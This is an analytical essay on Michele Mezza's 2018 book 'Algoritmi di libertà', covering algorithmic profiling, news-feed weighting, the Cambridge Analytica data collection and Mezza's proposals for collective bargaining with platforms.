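# Michele Mezza's "Algoritmi di libertà" (2018): computing power, domination and conflict

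## The book, its author and the Italy of early 2018

*Algoritmi di libertà* ("Algorithms of freedom") is an essay by the Italian journalist Michele Mezza about the software that ranks, recommends and profiles on the internet, and about who should control it. Donzelli published it in the spring of 2018 as number 305 in its Saggine series, priced at 18 euros. The subtitle, *La potenza del calcolo tra dominio e conflitto*, means roughly "the power of computation between domination and conflict". Its last two nouns reflect Mezza's argument that algorithms express the power of the companies that own them, and that users should therefore organise and bargain with those companies over what the algorithms do, through conflict if necessary.

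In a passage from *Algoritmi di libertà* that Donzelli printed on the cover, Mezza treats digital profiling as a matter of balancing powers in a democratic state. He asks whether such a pervasive power can belong only to whoever pays most, especially when the people being profiled do not even know about it. Every law, he argues, comes out of a conflict of interests and a social negotiation, but nobody yet has any experience of negotiating in the society of algorithms. Mezza disputes who controls the technology, but he favours the technology itself, and Donzelli advertised him as an author who feels no nostalgia and provocatively sides with the civilisation of the network. It described the book as a popular treatment with a very practical aim.

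Giulio Giorello, who taught philosophy of science at the University of Milan, wrote the preface. VareseNews' *Gli algoritmi governano la nostra vita* (2018) includes the passage in which he argues that algorithms are everywhere but not all-powerful, and that mathematical thought itself taught us this. He presumably had in mind results like Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop running. Giorello returned to the theme on 24 April 2018 at a discussion of the book in Milan, hosted by Fondazione Bassetti, a foundation concerned with responsible innovation. According to the foundation's summary, he said that some things are incomputable in principle, and that the danger lies in how people use and manage algorithms and in the lack of transparency. The remark about transparency is more useful for Mezza's purposes, because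 a company can order the news for millions of people without running into these mathematical limits.

### Four terms and a news feed

An algorithm is a finite list of steps that turns an input into an output, as in long division. The word comes from the name of the ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi, as Radman (2016) noted in *Tra De Kerckove e Giorello, il protagonista è l'algoritmo*. By early 2018 it also had a looser sense. Caroni (2018) observed in *L'algoritmo indiscreto* that Google and Amazon had turned something people dimly remembered from school mathematics into a magic formula that could read thoughts and anticipate desires. Donzelli's cover text opens with this looser sense, describing "algorithm" as now a synonym for social control, even among people who could not define it.

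A platform is a company-run digital service, such as Facebook or Google, through which people communicate, search or trade. Profiling means inferring a person's traits, tastes or likely choices from data about them. At the Milan discussion, the legal philosopher Giampaolo Azzoni pointed out that profiling algorithms presuppose classes of individuals, and that these classes change constantly. A profile in this sense is mainly a list of groups whose members have behaved in similar ways, rather than a description of one person.

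The order of a news feed depends on predictions about the reader and on weights the company chooses. Suppose that two posts are waiting when someone opens an app: a cousin's holiday photograph and an angry post about immigration. From the past behaviour of this reader and similar readers, the platform's software estimates a 30% chance that the reader will click on the photograph and a 2% chance that they will comment on it. For the angry post, the estimates are 10% and 8%. The software multiplies each chance by a weight, adds the results for each post, and puts the post with the higher score on top. If a click and a comment count equally, the photograph ranks first, by 0.32 to 0.18. If the company decides that a comment is worth five clicks, the angry post ranks first, by 0.50 to 0.40. The reader sees the new order but not the change in weight that caused it.

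Mezza had worried about feeds of this kind for some years. In a 2015 interview with La Voce di New York, he described the risk that Facebook would become the world's newsstand, turning all news into a single stream that would follow people around the social network according to profiles and timings the company worked out.

To an engineer, computing power (*potenza di calcolo*) is the number of operations a machine can perform in a given time. Mezza uses the term more broadly, for the capacity to process data at scale and the social power this gives its owners. Anyone can do the sum in the example above with a pencil, but doing it for every user many times a day, and learning from each click which weights work best, takes data centres and data that only a few companies have. Mezza therefore divides digital society into *calcolanti* and *calcolati*, those who calculate and those who are calculated.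 According to the cover's summary, Giorello's preface ties freedom to passing from "calculated" to "calculating", which gives an individual power.

### From newsrooms to algorithms

Mezza spent forty years at Rai, Italy's public broadcaster, according to the biographical note in Startmag's *What I think about the Report-Ranucci case*. He reported from the Soviet Union and China for Rai's radio news. In 1993 he worked on the plan to merge Rai's radio newsrooms, and in 1998 he drew up the project for its all-news television channel, RaiNews 24. By 2018 he was running PollicinAcademy, a research centre on mobile technology, and teaching at the Federico II University in Naples. Donzelli had already published his *Sono le news, bellezza* (2011), *Avevamo la luna* (2013) and *Giornalismi nella rete* (2015).

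Mezza's 2011 and 2015 titles are about journalism, and his mood changed between them. In 2011 he was mostly cheerful. In l'Unità's interview *Il futuro?* (2011), he said that citizens with smartphones now hunt the news while journalists gather and cook it, and that the journalist was turning from a solo singer into a disc jockey who selects and mixes other people's tracks. In VareseNews' *It is the midgets that win on the Internet* (2011), he called the internet a technology of social listening that lets an individual climb onto the backs of countless "midgets", whereas earlier thinkers had stood on the shoulders of giants. He said readers were ahead of journalists for the first time. He barely mentioned the companies that owned the new tools.

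One remark in that interview does anticipate the 2018 book. Mezza proposed that town councils put their planning maps on Google Maps, which would help them manage services such as traffic and make them an indispensable partner for every operator in the field. He later treated cities as one of the main candidates for bargaining with platforms, but in 2011 he presented the idea as good local administration and identified no opponent.

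Mezza came to see the big platforms as opponents gradually. VareseNews' *Giornalisti nella rete, a metà tra google e facebook* (2014) quotes him as saying that Google's algorithm is neither right-wing nor left-wing, but is not as cold as people think. A year later, in the subtitle of *Giornalismi nella rete*, he urged readers not to be subjects of Google or Facebook. When the novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco complained that social media had given a voice to legions of imbeciles, Mezza replied that being a subject is worse than being an imbecile, and that the real danger was silent submission to a few "samurai of the algorithm". His worry as a journalist about who edits the news had become a general worry about who writes the rules. He told La Voce di New York about a partial remedy, a plan at the University of Naples Federico II to bring philosophy, mathematics, sociology and computer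 science together and train people who could judge algorithms by their values and language.

### The outline and the manifesto

The idea of negotiating an algorithm appears in an undated outline that Mezza wrote with Toni Muzi Falconi, a public relations expert, ahead of two meetings in Rome and Milan. The outline almost certainly dates from late spring 2016, since it links to an April 2016 article and mentions a letter that Facebook had sent "a few days ago" to the chairman of the US Senate's commerce committee. Facebook sent that letter on 23 May 2016.

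In *Algoritmi*, Mezza and Muzi Falconi start from a commonplace of the sociology of consumption, that needing something already makes a person somewhat subordinate to whoever supplies it. They then ask whether anyone can call the digital giants' systems objective when the criteria of selection and cataloguing are unknown and there are no alternatives. They also ask who "negotiates" the algorithm, with whom, and with what values and interests.

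They see the user as more than a victim. Online reviews let people learn from others' experience before choosing, and users who lend credibility to a product or a story potentially have power. But the same data can be used to build profiles accurate enough to reveal what will shape a person's future decisions, and the software and servers between the parties make the relationship unequal. They ask whether the state, the citizen or the firm that runs the system gains power when a public administration goes digital. They close by proposing that users provide their data in return for use of the company's computing power.

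Their main example is weaker than they make it. They present Facebook's letter as an answer to charges that its automatic systems manipulate what people read. But the quarrel in Washington was chiefly about the contractors who edited Facebook's list of trending topics and who, according to press reports, had kept conservative news off it. The episode therefore provides little evidence about automatic sorting. It does help Mezza's case in another way, by showing that people made editorial choices in a product many users thought was automatic.

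Mezza kept testing the theme in public. In November 2016, he led a debate on the algorithm as an instrument of power at a journalism festival in Varese. The participants were Giorello, the sociologist Derrick de Kerckhove and the philosopher Fabio Minazzi. De Kerckhove warned of a shift from democracy to "datacracy". Giorello answered, somewhat mischievously by Radman's account, that Donald Trump had paradoxically restored democracy over technocracy.

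Mezza and Muzi Falconi also founded DigiDig, a discussion community of communication experts, computer scientists, academics and journalists, with a manifesto that anyone could sign on its website. The manifesto's title, *L'algoritmo come tecnologia della libertà?*, still ended in a question mark. They discussed it at Fondazione Bassetti in Milan on 8 March 2017, and the foundation's account quotes the main steps of the argument. The signatories argue that unequal access to information used to produce inequalities of wealth and power. Now, they say, the ability to recognise, modify and add to the intelligent systems that format people's lives is what counts, and the resulting inequality is vastly greater. The owners of the big platforms say that they provide a public space. If so, the signatories reply, the mechanisms that shape language and individual choices there must be "intelligible,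 shared, socially negotiable" and open to additions by others.

The argument is clever because it takes the companies at their word, but an owner can escape it by describing the service as a private product instead of a public space. Making an algorithm intelligible also doesn't make it negotiable, since a company could publish every weight in its news feed and refuse to change any of them. The manifesto asks for both, but it is an appeal to firms, associations, professions and institutions, and it names nobody with the leverage to make a platform negotiate. By 2018 Mezza had candidates, listed on the book's cover: cities, territories, universities, professional categories and groups of consumers.

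### March 2018

In the Italian election of 4 March 2018, the Five Star Movement, which had grown out of a comedian's blog, became the largest single party, and the nationalist League overtook its allies on the right. On 17 March, newspapers in London and New York reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users for use in election campaigns. Donzelli's cover file is stamped 13 March, so the cover question about profiling for whoever pays most predates the scandal that made it topical.

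Vincenzo Vita, a politician and media columnist, connected the three events in *Se gli algoritmi non si coniugano con la libertà*, an article for the left-wing daily *il manifesto*. He credits Mezza with being one of the few people who had paid attention to the Cambridge Analytica affair before it broke. He notes that Luigi Di Maio and Matteo Salvini, the leaders of the two winning parties, both thanked the network after the vote. He is sure that online messaging influenced the result, but he doesn't measure the effect, says Mezza is right not to try, and concedes that the two parties would have won anyway. At the Milan discussion in April, Piero Bassetti saw the election as a sign that the quantity of information was eroding its quality. The vote explains why Italian readers were ready for a book like this, but it is very weak evidence that algorithms decided anything in Italy.

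### What is in the book

Fondazione Bassetti has published the complete table of contents. In translation, with a few of the subheadings, it runs as follows:

1. *Algorithms of freedom: a tautology or an oxymoron?* ("Thinking is calculating", "From free speech to open source", "Even the pope calculates")
2. *The pact with algorithms* ("The state as Leviathan?", "Sovereignty without numbers", "The algorithm goes to school")
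3. *The bot as medium* ("The software is the content", "An unconsciously executable action", "The network is not a medium")
4. *From the algorithm in the nation to the algorithm of the nation* ("Votes are calculated, not counted", "The algorithm-nation", "The billionaire's revolt")
5. *A strange soldier advances* ("The data barons", "Calculated and calculating under the bridges", "The bargained language")
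6. *The momentary party of "molecular rebelliousness"* ("Is the Church a form of party?", "Lenin's start-up", "Obama's parties")
7. Conclusions: *The algorithm as back door of democracy* ("The elections of retrotopia", "The singularity of the blockchain", "Politics as an antidote")

The chapters cover a lot for a short popular essay, moving from freedom and the state, through the media and elections, to schools, work and political parties. Their headings give Mezza's topics but not his arguments, though other sources clarify a few of them. The third chapter's "unconsciously executable action" matches his statement in Milan that the algorithm is the only social process in the history of knowledge that people can carry out without being aware of it, and that civilisation begins when they do so consciously. If Vita reads the book correctly, the "algorithm-nation" of the fourth chapter is China,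 with its digital wall against foreign networks. Vita also describes the "molecular" rebellions of the sixth as challenges that expose the network's syntax and languages until a different common sense forms.

The only openly available online sources for the book's content are the cover, this table of contents, the excerpt from Giorello's preface, and reports by reviewers and event organisers. The cover passage on profiling is in quotation marks and is the best evidence of Mezza's own wording. Blitz Quotidiano's *Ricominciamo dall'algoritmo* repeats it in a notice for a seminar in Rome on 3 May 2018. The rest of the cover is publisher's copy. Mezza's remarks in Milan are good evidence of his views that April, though he may have put things differently in the book.

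Reviewers' accounts of the book need to be read with more care. Citing Mezza, Vita writes that special counsel Robert Mueller devoted 37 pages to Italy in his document on interference in the American election. Mueller's February 2018 indictment of a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts was 37 pages long in total and dealt with the United States. Either Mezza or Vita seems to have mistaken the length of the whole document for that of a chapter on Italy. Vita also describes "retrotopia", the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's word for utopias placed in a lost past, as healthy, though Bauman used it to diagnose what was going wrong.

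## Algorithms as the power of those who own them

On the cover of Mezza's book, Donzelli asks who really holds the keys to the algorithms. It suggests that behind their apparent neutrality lies a strategy for steering and governing society, which their "owners" control more and more tightly. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Algorithms look like neutral mathematics.
2. In fact they contain choices about what to count and what to aim for.
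3. A few owners make those choices, out of sight of the people they affect.
4. People adapt to the algorithms, first in what they do and then in how they think.
5. So owning algorithms is a form of social power.

In the review that Blitz Quotidiano reposted, Vita quotes a more abstract sentence from the book, where Mezza writes that algorithms "as such", with no other linguistic mediation, "constitute the space where power is built". Vita connects this idea to the sociologist Manuel Castells, who wrote in 2007 that the media do not hold power but are by and large the space where it is decided. Mezza seems to have replaced the media with algorithms. But the quoted sentence supports the conclusion above only if somebody controls that space.

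### Neutral numbers

Social scientists widely accept that algorithms are not neutral, although they look it. Airoldi and Gambetta (2018) made the scholarly case in *Sul mito della neutralità algoritmica*, published in the same year as Mezza's book, without citing him. They trace the myth of neutrality back to the philosopher Leibniz, who hoped to settle every dispute by calculation. They argue that it appeals to people today because when a machine takes over a decision, human beings and their prejudices seem to disappear from it.

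Airoldi and Gambetta's simplest counterexample is a program for telling huskies from wolves. Researchers at the University of Washington deliberately trained it on photographs in which the wolves always stood in snow (the huskies, in Airoldi and Gambetta's account), and it learned to detect snow. Snow did separate the two sets of pictures, so the fault lay in the choice of pictures.

But better pictures would fix that fault, so the example doesn't show that an algorithm has to contain anybody's values. Their example of Compas, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, comes closer to showing this. Airoldi and Gambetta cite a study in which small groups of people with little or no legal training predicted reoffending about as well as Compas, and an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that found racial bias in its scores. The dispute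 that followed was partly about what "bias" means, and a made-up example shows why data alone could not settle it.

Suppose that 50 of every 100 defendants in one group reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in another. A program flags some of them as dangerous. In both groups it catches 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of its flags are correct. In the first group it flags 50 people, 30 of them correctly, which leaves 20 wrong flags among the 50 who do not reoffend. In the second it flags 20 people, 12 of them correctly, which leaves 8 wrong flags among 80. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, evening out one kind of error makes another uneven, so somebody has to decide which error is worse.

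So the premise that algorithms contain choices is sound, but it doesn't follow that they contain the *owner's* purposes. In September 2017 the British broadcaster Channel 4 reported that Amazon's page for a certain chemical recommended other ingredients for a home-made bomb, along with steel ball bearings. As Airoldi and Gambetta explain, the software was only matching products that people often bought together. Presumably nobody at Amazon wanted this result, but the company then said that it filtered suggestions through a blacklist of keywords, which it would update. Although the pattern came from customers, only Amazon could change what the software did with it, and that control matters more to Mezza's argument than what the company intended.

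### Who calculates

Facebook offers an example of a choice that users could not see. In January 2018 it announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful" interactions. Airoldi and Gambetta point out that "meaningful" then means whatever the company's statistical model measures. Documents leaked in 2021 showed that from 2017 the ranking formula had counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero in 2020.

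The owners are also few. In April 2023 the European Commission put 19 services, each with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, under its strictest supervision. Mezza (2023), in *La potenza di calcolo come scontro fra calcolanti e calcolati*, counts them as 19 companies, but Google alone owned five of the services, so ownership is even more concentrated than he suggests. The secrecy has weakened a little since 2018. EU law now obliges platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommendation systems, although these reveal much less than the weights would. The owners do not see everything either, because with machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, even the engineers may be unable to explain a particular result.

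In the 2023 essay, awareness separates the *calcolanti*, who set the calculations, from the *calcolati*, whom the calculations profile and steer. Mezza credits the media theorist Alexander Galloway with the idea behind his remark in Milan about unconscious execution, and adds that an algorithm turns meaning into behaviour. On this account, the *calcolati* carry out instructions without knowing it.

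Mezza mostly takes for granted that people obey code as computers do, which needs evidence of its own. In *Protocol* (2004), Galloway called code a machine for converting meaning into action, but a computer must execute its code, while a reader can ignore the post at the top of the feed.

People also don't divide neatly into those who calculate and those who are calculated. A shopkeeper who buys targeted advertising profiles others and is also profiled. Mezza has come round to something like this view. Giovannelli's *La guerra che non vediamo* (2026) reproduces a passage from his latest book in which everyone becomes hunter and prey, calculating and calculated. He repeated the point at a public talk reported by VareseNews (2026), where he also argued that sovereignty is moving from states to computing centres. The two ideas are compatible if "calculating" comes in degrees. The shopkeeper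 chooses an audience, but only from options the platform has defined. A workable test of who belongs among the *calcolanti* is therefore whether they can change the criteria, rather than whether they use the machine.

### Thinking in the algorithm's terms

The most ambitious premise concerns how we think. According to the cover text, we lose our freedom less because our data are used to condition our lives than because our thinking conforms to the "semantic forms" of prescriptive algorithms, which direct behaviour as well as describe it. Donzelli writes that the brain is at stake more than consumption.

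The cover does not define "semantic forms", but the 2016 outline uses a similar term. In it, Mezza and Muzi Falconi described the "semantic structure" of the digital giants and listed its parts as languages, ways of getting access, the selection of content and the systems for cataloguing it. A star rating is a small example. It turns an evening in a restaurant into a number from one to five, and a diner who rates enough meals may start to think of them as numbers.

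The cover text also does not explain why this should be worse than the misuse of data. One plausible reason is that people whose data a company exploits still have their own standards for judging it, so they can get angry, withhold the data or call for a law. People who have adopted the system's categories have less basis for objecting, because the results look like common sense to them. Conformity would also make people easier to predict, and so strengthen the profiling. Mezza made a similar argument in an interview with Santaniello (2022), *Live Chat con Michele Mezza su Net-war Ucraina*, where he said that companies no longer just aim offers at a profile but guide the personality itself towards whatever average is most profitable. He said Spotify could make people like, in five years' time, exactly the music it had decided to produce, but he offered no evidence that it can.

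The experiments on news feeds give the premise only modest support. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The users saw different material and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, raised or lowered the amount of hostile partisan material in X users' feeds for about ten days, and feelings towards the other party moved by roughly two points on a 100-point scale.

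Both teams measured political attitudes over days or months, whereas Mezza worries about effects on concepts and habits of mind over years. Agarwal and colleagues come closer to testing this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025). They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, some of them with an AI system suggesting how to finish their sentences. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more American in style. The experiment was small, used a tool that few people had in 2018, and tested writing rather than belief, but Mezza's premise needs this kind of evidence. Conformity of thought is a reasonable worry, but for now it is the weakest part of his argument.

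### Cambridge Analytica, step by step

Mezza told Santaniello that Cambridge Analytica was the "most brutal and effective" emblem of this procedure. He said computing power made it possible to single out a few hundred thousand voters in contestable constituencies and bombard each of them with personalised information until they moved in the desired direction.

The best record of the data collection is the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Phillips. The Commission accepted the facts in it because the company, by then bankrupt, did not contest them. In the summer of 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge, paid Americans a few dollars each to fill in a survey and connect an app to their Facebook accounts. Half of the participants at first refused to connect the app. Kogan and the company then added an assurance that it would not download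 names or other identifying information. This was false, because the app collected each user's Facebook ID. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people took part. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data on their friends, which added another 50 to 65 million people, at least 30 million of them identifiable Americans.

Kogan then used the participants' answers and the public Facebook pages they had "liked" to train an algorithm that predicted the answers from the likes alone. It scored people on five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. He could then score the participants' friends, who had answered no questions. In the earlier research he built on, liking George W. Bush, hip-hop and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* could point to a conservative and conventional personality. Kogan generally wanted at least ten likes before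 he trusted a score. The company and its affiliate paid over $500,000 for the app and the analysis, or about two cents for each identifiable American.

A campaign can use a personality score only if it knows which voter the score belongs to. According to the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), the partners matched Facebook profiles to voter records by name, date of birth and location. The company then had a file with addresses, commercial data, voting frequency, likely party and predicted traits. It computed further scores for partisanship and similar qualities, and used them to find groups of people campaigns might target. In some of its projects, AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that placed advertisements for the group, sorted voters by how persuadable they seemed.

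The final step was to match the message to the voter's personality. La Voce di New York (2018) described an example from a sales presentation about gun rights by Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive. An anxious and conscientious voter would see a message showing a burglar breaking into a house, while a conservative, agreeable voter would see one showing a father taking his son hunting. The article considered it highly likely that this system had decided both the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election.

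The evidence doesn't support that. The ICO examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and reported to Parliament in October 2020. It concluded that Kogan's data could not have been used on British voters in the referendum, because the data he passed on concerned Americans. The company's methods were mostly standard and ran on freely available software. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data than for those in it, and some of its own staff doubted them. The ICO suspected that some of the data had been used in the 2016 presidential campaign, but it could not determine which data, or in which part of a campaign.

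Some newspapers took this letter as an acquittal. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) correctly objected that the letter was long but limited in scope and did not clear everyone of wrongdoing. The ICO had fined Facebook £500,000 and still saw "systemic vulnerabilities" in democratic systems. It had investigated how people handled data and never tried to count changed votes. The affair is therefore strong evidence that companies took data by deception, but very weak evidence that using the data changed how people voted.

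Mezza's narrower version, about a few hundred thousand voters in the right places, is harder to dismiss, because small shifts can decide close elections. Trump won Michigan in 2016 by 10,704 votes. A campaign that reached 300,000 of his voters there could have reversed the result by getting fewer than 2% of them to switch to Clinton. Recent evidence on whether personalised messages can do even that is mixed. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or an AI model. When the model had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and party, it was more persuasive than a human 64% of the time, leaving out ties. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human.

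Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller effect from personalisation in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), a far larger study with almost 77,000 participants and 19 models. Personalisation moved opinions by less than one percentage point. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both studies measured opinions after a conversation rather than votes after a campaign, so neither reproduces what Cambridge Analytica sold. But the larger study fits the cover text better than it fits Mezza's account of the scandal, because the most effective method was available to whoever trained the model, and knowing the individual voter added little.

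Airoldi and Gambetta had seen the problem by 2018. They say the idea of Cambridge Analytica as a magic weapon of mass persuasion is itself a myth, which even critical media believed. A critic who doubts that algorithms are objective should also doubt a salesman's claims about how well they work. Mezza was more careful in the book than in the interview four years later. According to Vita, he gave no figure in the book for the effect on the Italian vote.

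Others in Italy were calmer from the start. The economist Puglisi (2018), in *Chi ha paura dei big data?*, suggested worrying less about political persuasion than about commercial persuasion, and noted that data collection begins with a user's choice to give up privacy for a personalised service. The first point still holds up fairly well, but the second doesn't fit this case, because over 99% of the people in Kogan's data were friends of the app's users and had made no such choice, beyond leaving a privacy setting open.

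### The owner or the calculation

Mezza's later texts differ on whether the power of algorithms lies with their owners or in calculation itself. In 2022 he told Santaniello to avoid the fairy tale of a clash between humans and algorithms, because behind an automatic system there is always an owner who has paid for it to obtain a result and power. In the 2023 essay, he describes calculation as authoritarian by nature, whoever owns it. He quotes the mathematician Paolo Zellini, who attributes the potentially despotic character of algorithms to their prescriptive structure.

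The two versions call for different remedies. If the problem is who owns the algorithms, a government could help by breaking up the companies, buying them or building public alternatives. If the problem is calculation itself, a state-owned feed would be as bad as Facebook's, and people would need ways to inspect, contest or refuse automatic decisions, whoever runs them. An Italian case favours the second view, because it involved no platform profiting from people's clicks. In 2016 the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools, and sent some of them far from home without being able to explain why. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled that such a procedure must be knowable and open to review by a judge.

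Mezza does not choose between them. In the same 2023 essay he wants calculation to stop being proprietary because, he argues, an algorithm is always a social product and never a private invention. He adds that this is why nobody can patent one. That claim is too strong, since Stanford University patented PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine. He grants that many cages are better than a few, but insists that an asymmetry remains even when a democratic state holds the keys. He writes that Italy lacks a Legacoop of the algorithm more than it lacks an IRI. Legacoop is a federation of cooperatives, and IRI was the state holding company that once owned much of Italian industry.

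The preference for cooperatives suggests a way to reconcile the two statements. A prescriptive algorithm gives orders whoever owns it, but the owner controls who can rewrite them. In a cooperative, the people who receive the orders could also change them, which neither a private company nor a ministry normally allows. But then whether calculation is authoritarian depends on who owns it, and Mezza should have dropped the claim that ownership makes no difference. Airoldi and Gambetta avoid this difficulty by asking both for explainable systems, so that people can find hidden biases, and for shared sovereignty over algorithms, extending from communities of programmers to ordinary users. The demand for explainable systems applies to public agencies as well as companies, since an agency can be just as opaque. The demand for shared sovereignty is directed against treating algorithms as commercial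 property.

Giorello's preface is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 formula. In the passage translated in VareseNews' *Algorithms govern our lives* (2018), he describes mathematical thought as a pervasive power too, but one that reflects on itself and is therefore "free and liberating". He wants to start from this capacity for reflection, so that algorithms become allies in a progressive emancipation instead of instruments of domination. This is optimistic, because mathematicians examine the limits of their own methods, whereas a company has little reason to examine the limits of its news feed. But Mezza needs some of this optimism, because if calculation were authoritarian in itself, anyone who passed from calculated to calculating would only be joining those who dominate.

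## Computation as something to bargain and fight over

Mezza wants people to gain power over computation collectively, by bargaining with its owners. In the book's cover text, he traces every law to a conflict of interests and a negotiation. He argues that no comparable process exists for algorithms and that one must be built.

"Every law" is an exaggeration, since parliaments pass many laws that nobody fights over. But he needs only the weaker idea that rules dividing power between two groups tend to be fairer when both helped shape them. The other premise also needs narrowing, because people had already fought over the law on data. Companies and privacy campaigners had lobbied for years over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to apply in May 2018. But people still had no regular way to argue about a particular algorithm with the company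 that ran it.

The cover text calls for a "new social contract". For Hobbes and Rousseau, individuals agree with one another to set up a common authority. Mezza's version is closer to a collective labour agreement, in which two unequal sides with opposed interests settle terms for a while and later renegotiate them. In the 2023 essay, Mezza borrows the historian Yuval Noah Harari's phrase that modernity is a pact. Mezza describes industrial capitalism as a pact between owners and labour, and says the parties today are those who calculate and those who are calculated.

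### What the two sides would bargain over

Mezza's texts contain at least four demands, which the earlier example of a news feed with a holiday photograph and an angry post can illustrate. The mildest is disclosure. Users of that feed would learn that a comment counts as much as five clicks. In 2018, VareseNews described this demand as checking whether an algorithm's content matches its stated purposes.

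Users could then bargain over the criteria. With the estimates in that example, the two posts tie when a comment is worth about 3.3 clicks. If users negotiated the weight of a comment down to three clicks, the photograph would rank first again. Reprogramming would go further and let outsiders change the formula itself, for instance by adding a penalty for posts that fact-checkers have found false. The last demand is for users to have access to the company's computing power for their own purposes.

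Mezza and Muzi Falconi had already turned that last demand into an offer in their 2016 outline: you may use my data for free if I may use your computing power for free. They gave it as an example of the transparent reciprocity that users might "nudge" the technology empires towards.

Bargaining for computing power makes sense mainly for groups, because one person would get little from it. Facebook took in about $16 per user worldwide in 2016. If it had spent all of that on computing for each user, at roughly ten cents an hour for a modest rented server, each would have had a server for about a week. A city of a million users would have had $16 million to spend, enough for serious work on traffic or hospital waiting lists.

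The exchange would let users set their own problems. A company could answer that people already use its computing power whenever they search or look up a route, but in those cases the company decides what counts as a good answer. The exchange would leave the news feed unchanged, however. One person's threat to withhold data is also weak, because a platform can infer a lot about someone from people who resemble them.

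Companies have since opened up some of their computing power, on their own terms. In 2023 Mezza described ChatGPT and similar tools as an undoubted social emancipation, because they give many people what only elites had before. He added that users remain vulnerable to interference from the systems' owners.

### The assembly line and the Workers' Statute

Mezza's model for this is the twentieth-century factory. He told Santaniello in 2022 that the assembly line was a terrible and inhuman technology until the labour movement civilised and democratised it through conflict. The comparison with a prescriptive algorithm is a good one because the speed of the line determines what a worker does next, management sets that speed, and a union can bargain over it without abolishing the line.

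In 1970, after the strikes of the "hot autumn" of 1969, Italy passed the Workers' Statute, which protected free opinion and union activity in the workplace. Mezza also argues in the 2023 essay that these rights would have had no practical effect without factory councils, which workers elected, and zone councils, which linked the workplaces of a district. He asks who will now do the job of the FLM, the federation that Italy's three rival metalworkers' unions formed in 1972.

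The FLM bargained with owners and left them in place, so it is a different remedy from IRI and Legacoop, which both stand for changes of ownership. Mezza wants something like Legacoop to reprogram what the market supplies, and something like the FLM to make the companies concede.

Along with the campaigns against harmful factory conditions, Mezza recalls the "150 hours", the paid study leave that metalworkers won in 1973, and its use in teaching delegates about scientific findings. This may be the most useful part of the analogy, because workers who can't follow the chemistry of a solvent are badly placed to bargain over it, and users who can't follow a ranking formula have the same problem.

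The Statute complicates Mezza's account of what came first, though, because the law supplied some of the leverage that he credits to the councils. Article 4 let employers install equipment that could monitor workers remotely only if workplace representatives agreed or, failing that, the labour inspectorate gave permission. Article 28 gave unions a fast court procedure against employers who obstructed them.

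A bigger difficulty is that factory workers could stop the line. They worked in one building and knew each other, and a stoppage at one point left everyone further along with nothing to do. Someone who quits Facebook costs it a few dollars a year and loses touch with friends. Mezza pointed Santaniello to the people then leaving Twitter for Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, as a sign that users were becoming aware of themselves as a collective. But the move was weak as a strike, since Mastodon peaked at about 2.5 million monthly users that winter, while Twitter had more than 200 million a day, and many of the newcomers soon stopped using Mastodon.

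### Cities, universities and professions

By 2023 Mezza more or less accepted this. He wrote that workers, consumers and users are "ineffective categories", and that negotiators must be able to hurt their adversary or they will never get to negotiate. The book's cover had presented its five candidates as communities of users. In the 2022 interview, he saw no general class able to contest the programming of calculation, and looked instead to groups that help create value in the digital market. He still included cities, universities and professions, but no longer included territories and consumer groups.

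Mezza thinks cities have leverage because they are customers. As they become "smart cities", they hand services and powers to private firms, and he claims that much of the big platforms' revenue comes from this. That is wrong for at least Google and Facebook, which earn most of their revenue from advertising.

Mezza's model is the *piano regolatore*, the master plan with which an Italian council decides what owners may build on their land. The national planning law dates from 1942, although he says that cities invented the plan in the 1960s to fight property speculators. The plans did become politically contested in the 1960s, and he recalls that parties acquired expertise and architects became political leaders. He now wants a master plan "of intelligences and memories".

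Mezza doesn't spell out what such a plan would contain, but the parallel suggests that a council would map the automated systems and stores of data in its territory, as it maps plots of land, and attach conditions to each. Suppose a navigation app sends drivers down a narrow street past a primary school to save them two minutes. The council could offer live data on roadworks and buses, which the app needs, on condition that the app avoids the street between eight and nine in the morning and the company shares its traffic counts with the city. If the company refused, the council could close the street to through traffic at that hour, and the app would have to send drivers another way.

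Some cities have bargained with technology companies in this way. Barcelona put a clause in its contract with Vodafone requiring the company to give the city machine-readable data every month. In Toronto, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs proposed a plan covering 190 acres of the waterfront. Residents protested, and the public development agency cut it to 12 acres in 2019. The company abandoned the project the next year, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. These cities could bargain because the firms wanted their contracts or land. A company running a news feed needs neither, so the master plan works best for the algorithms furthest from Mezza's original worry about how people think.

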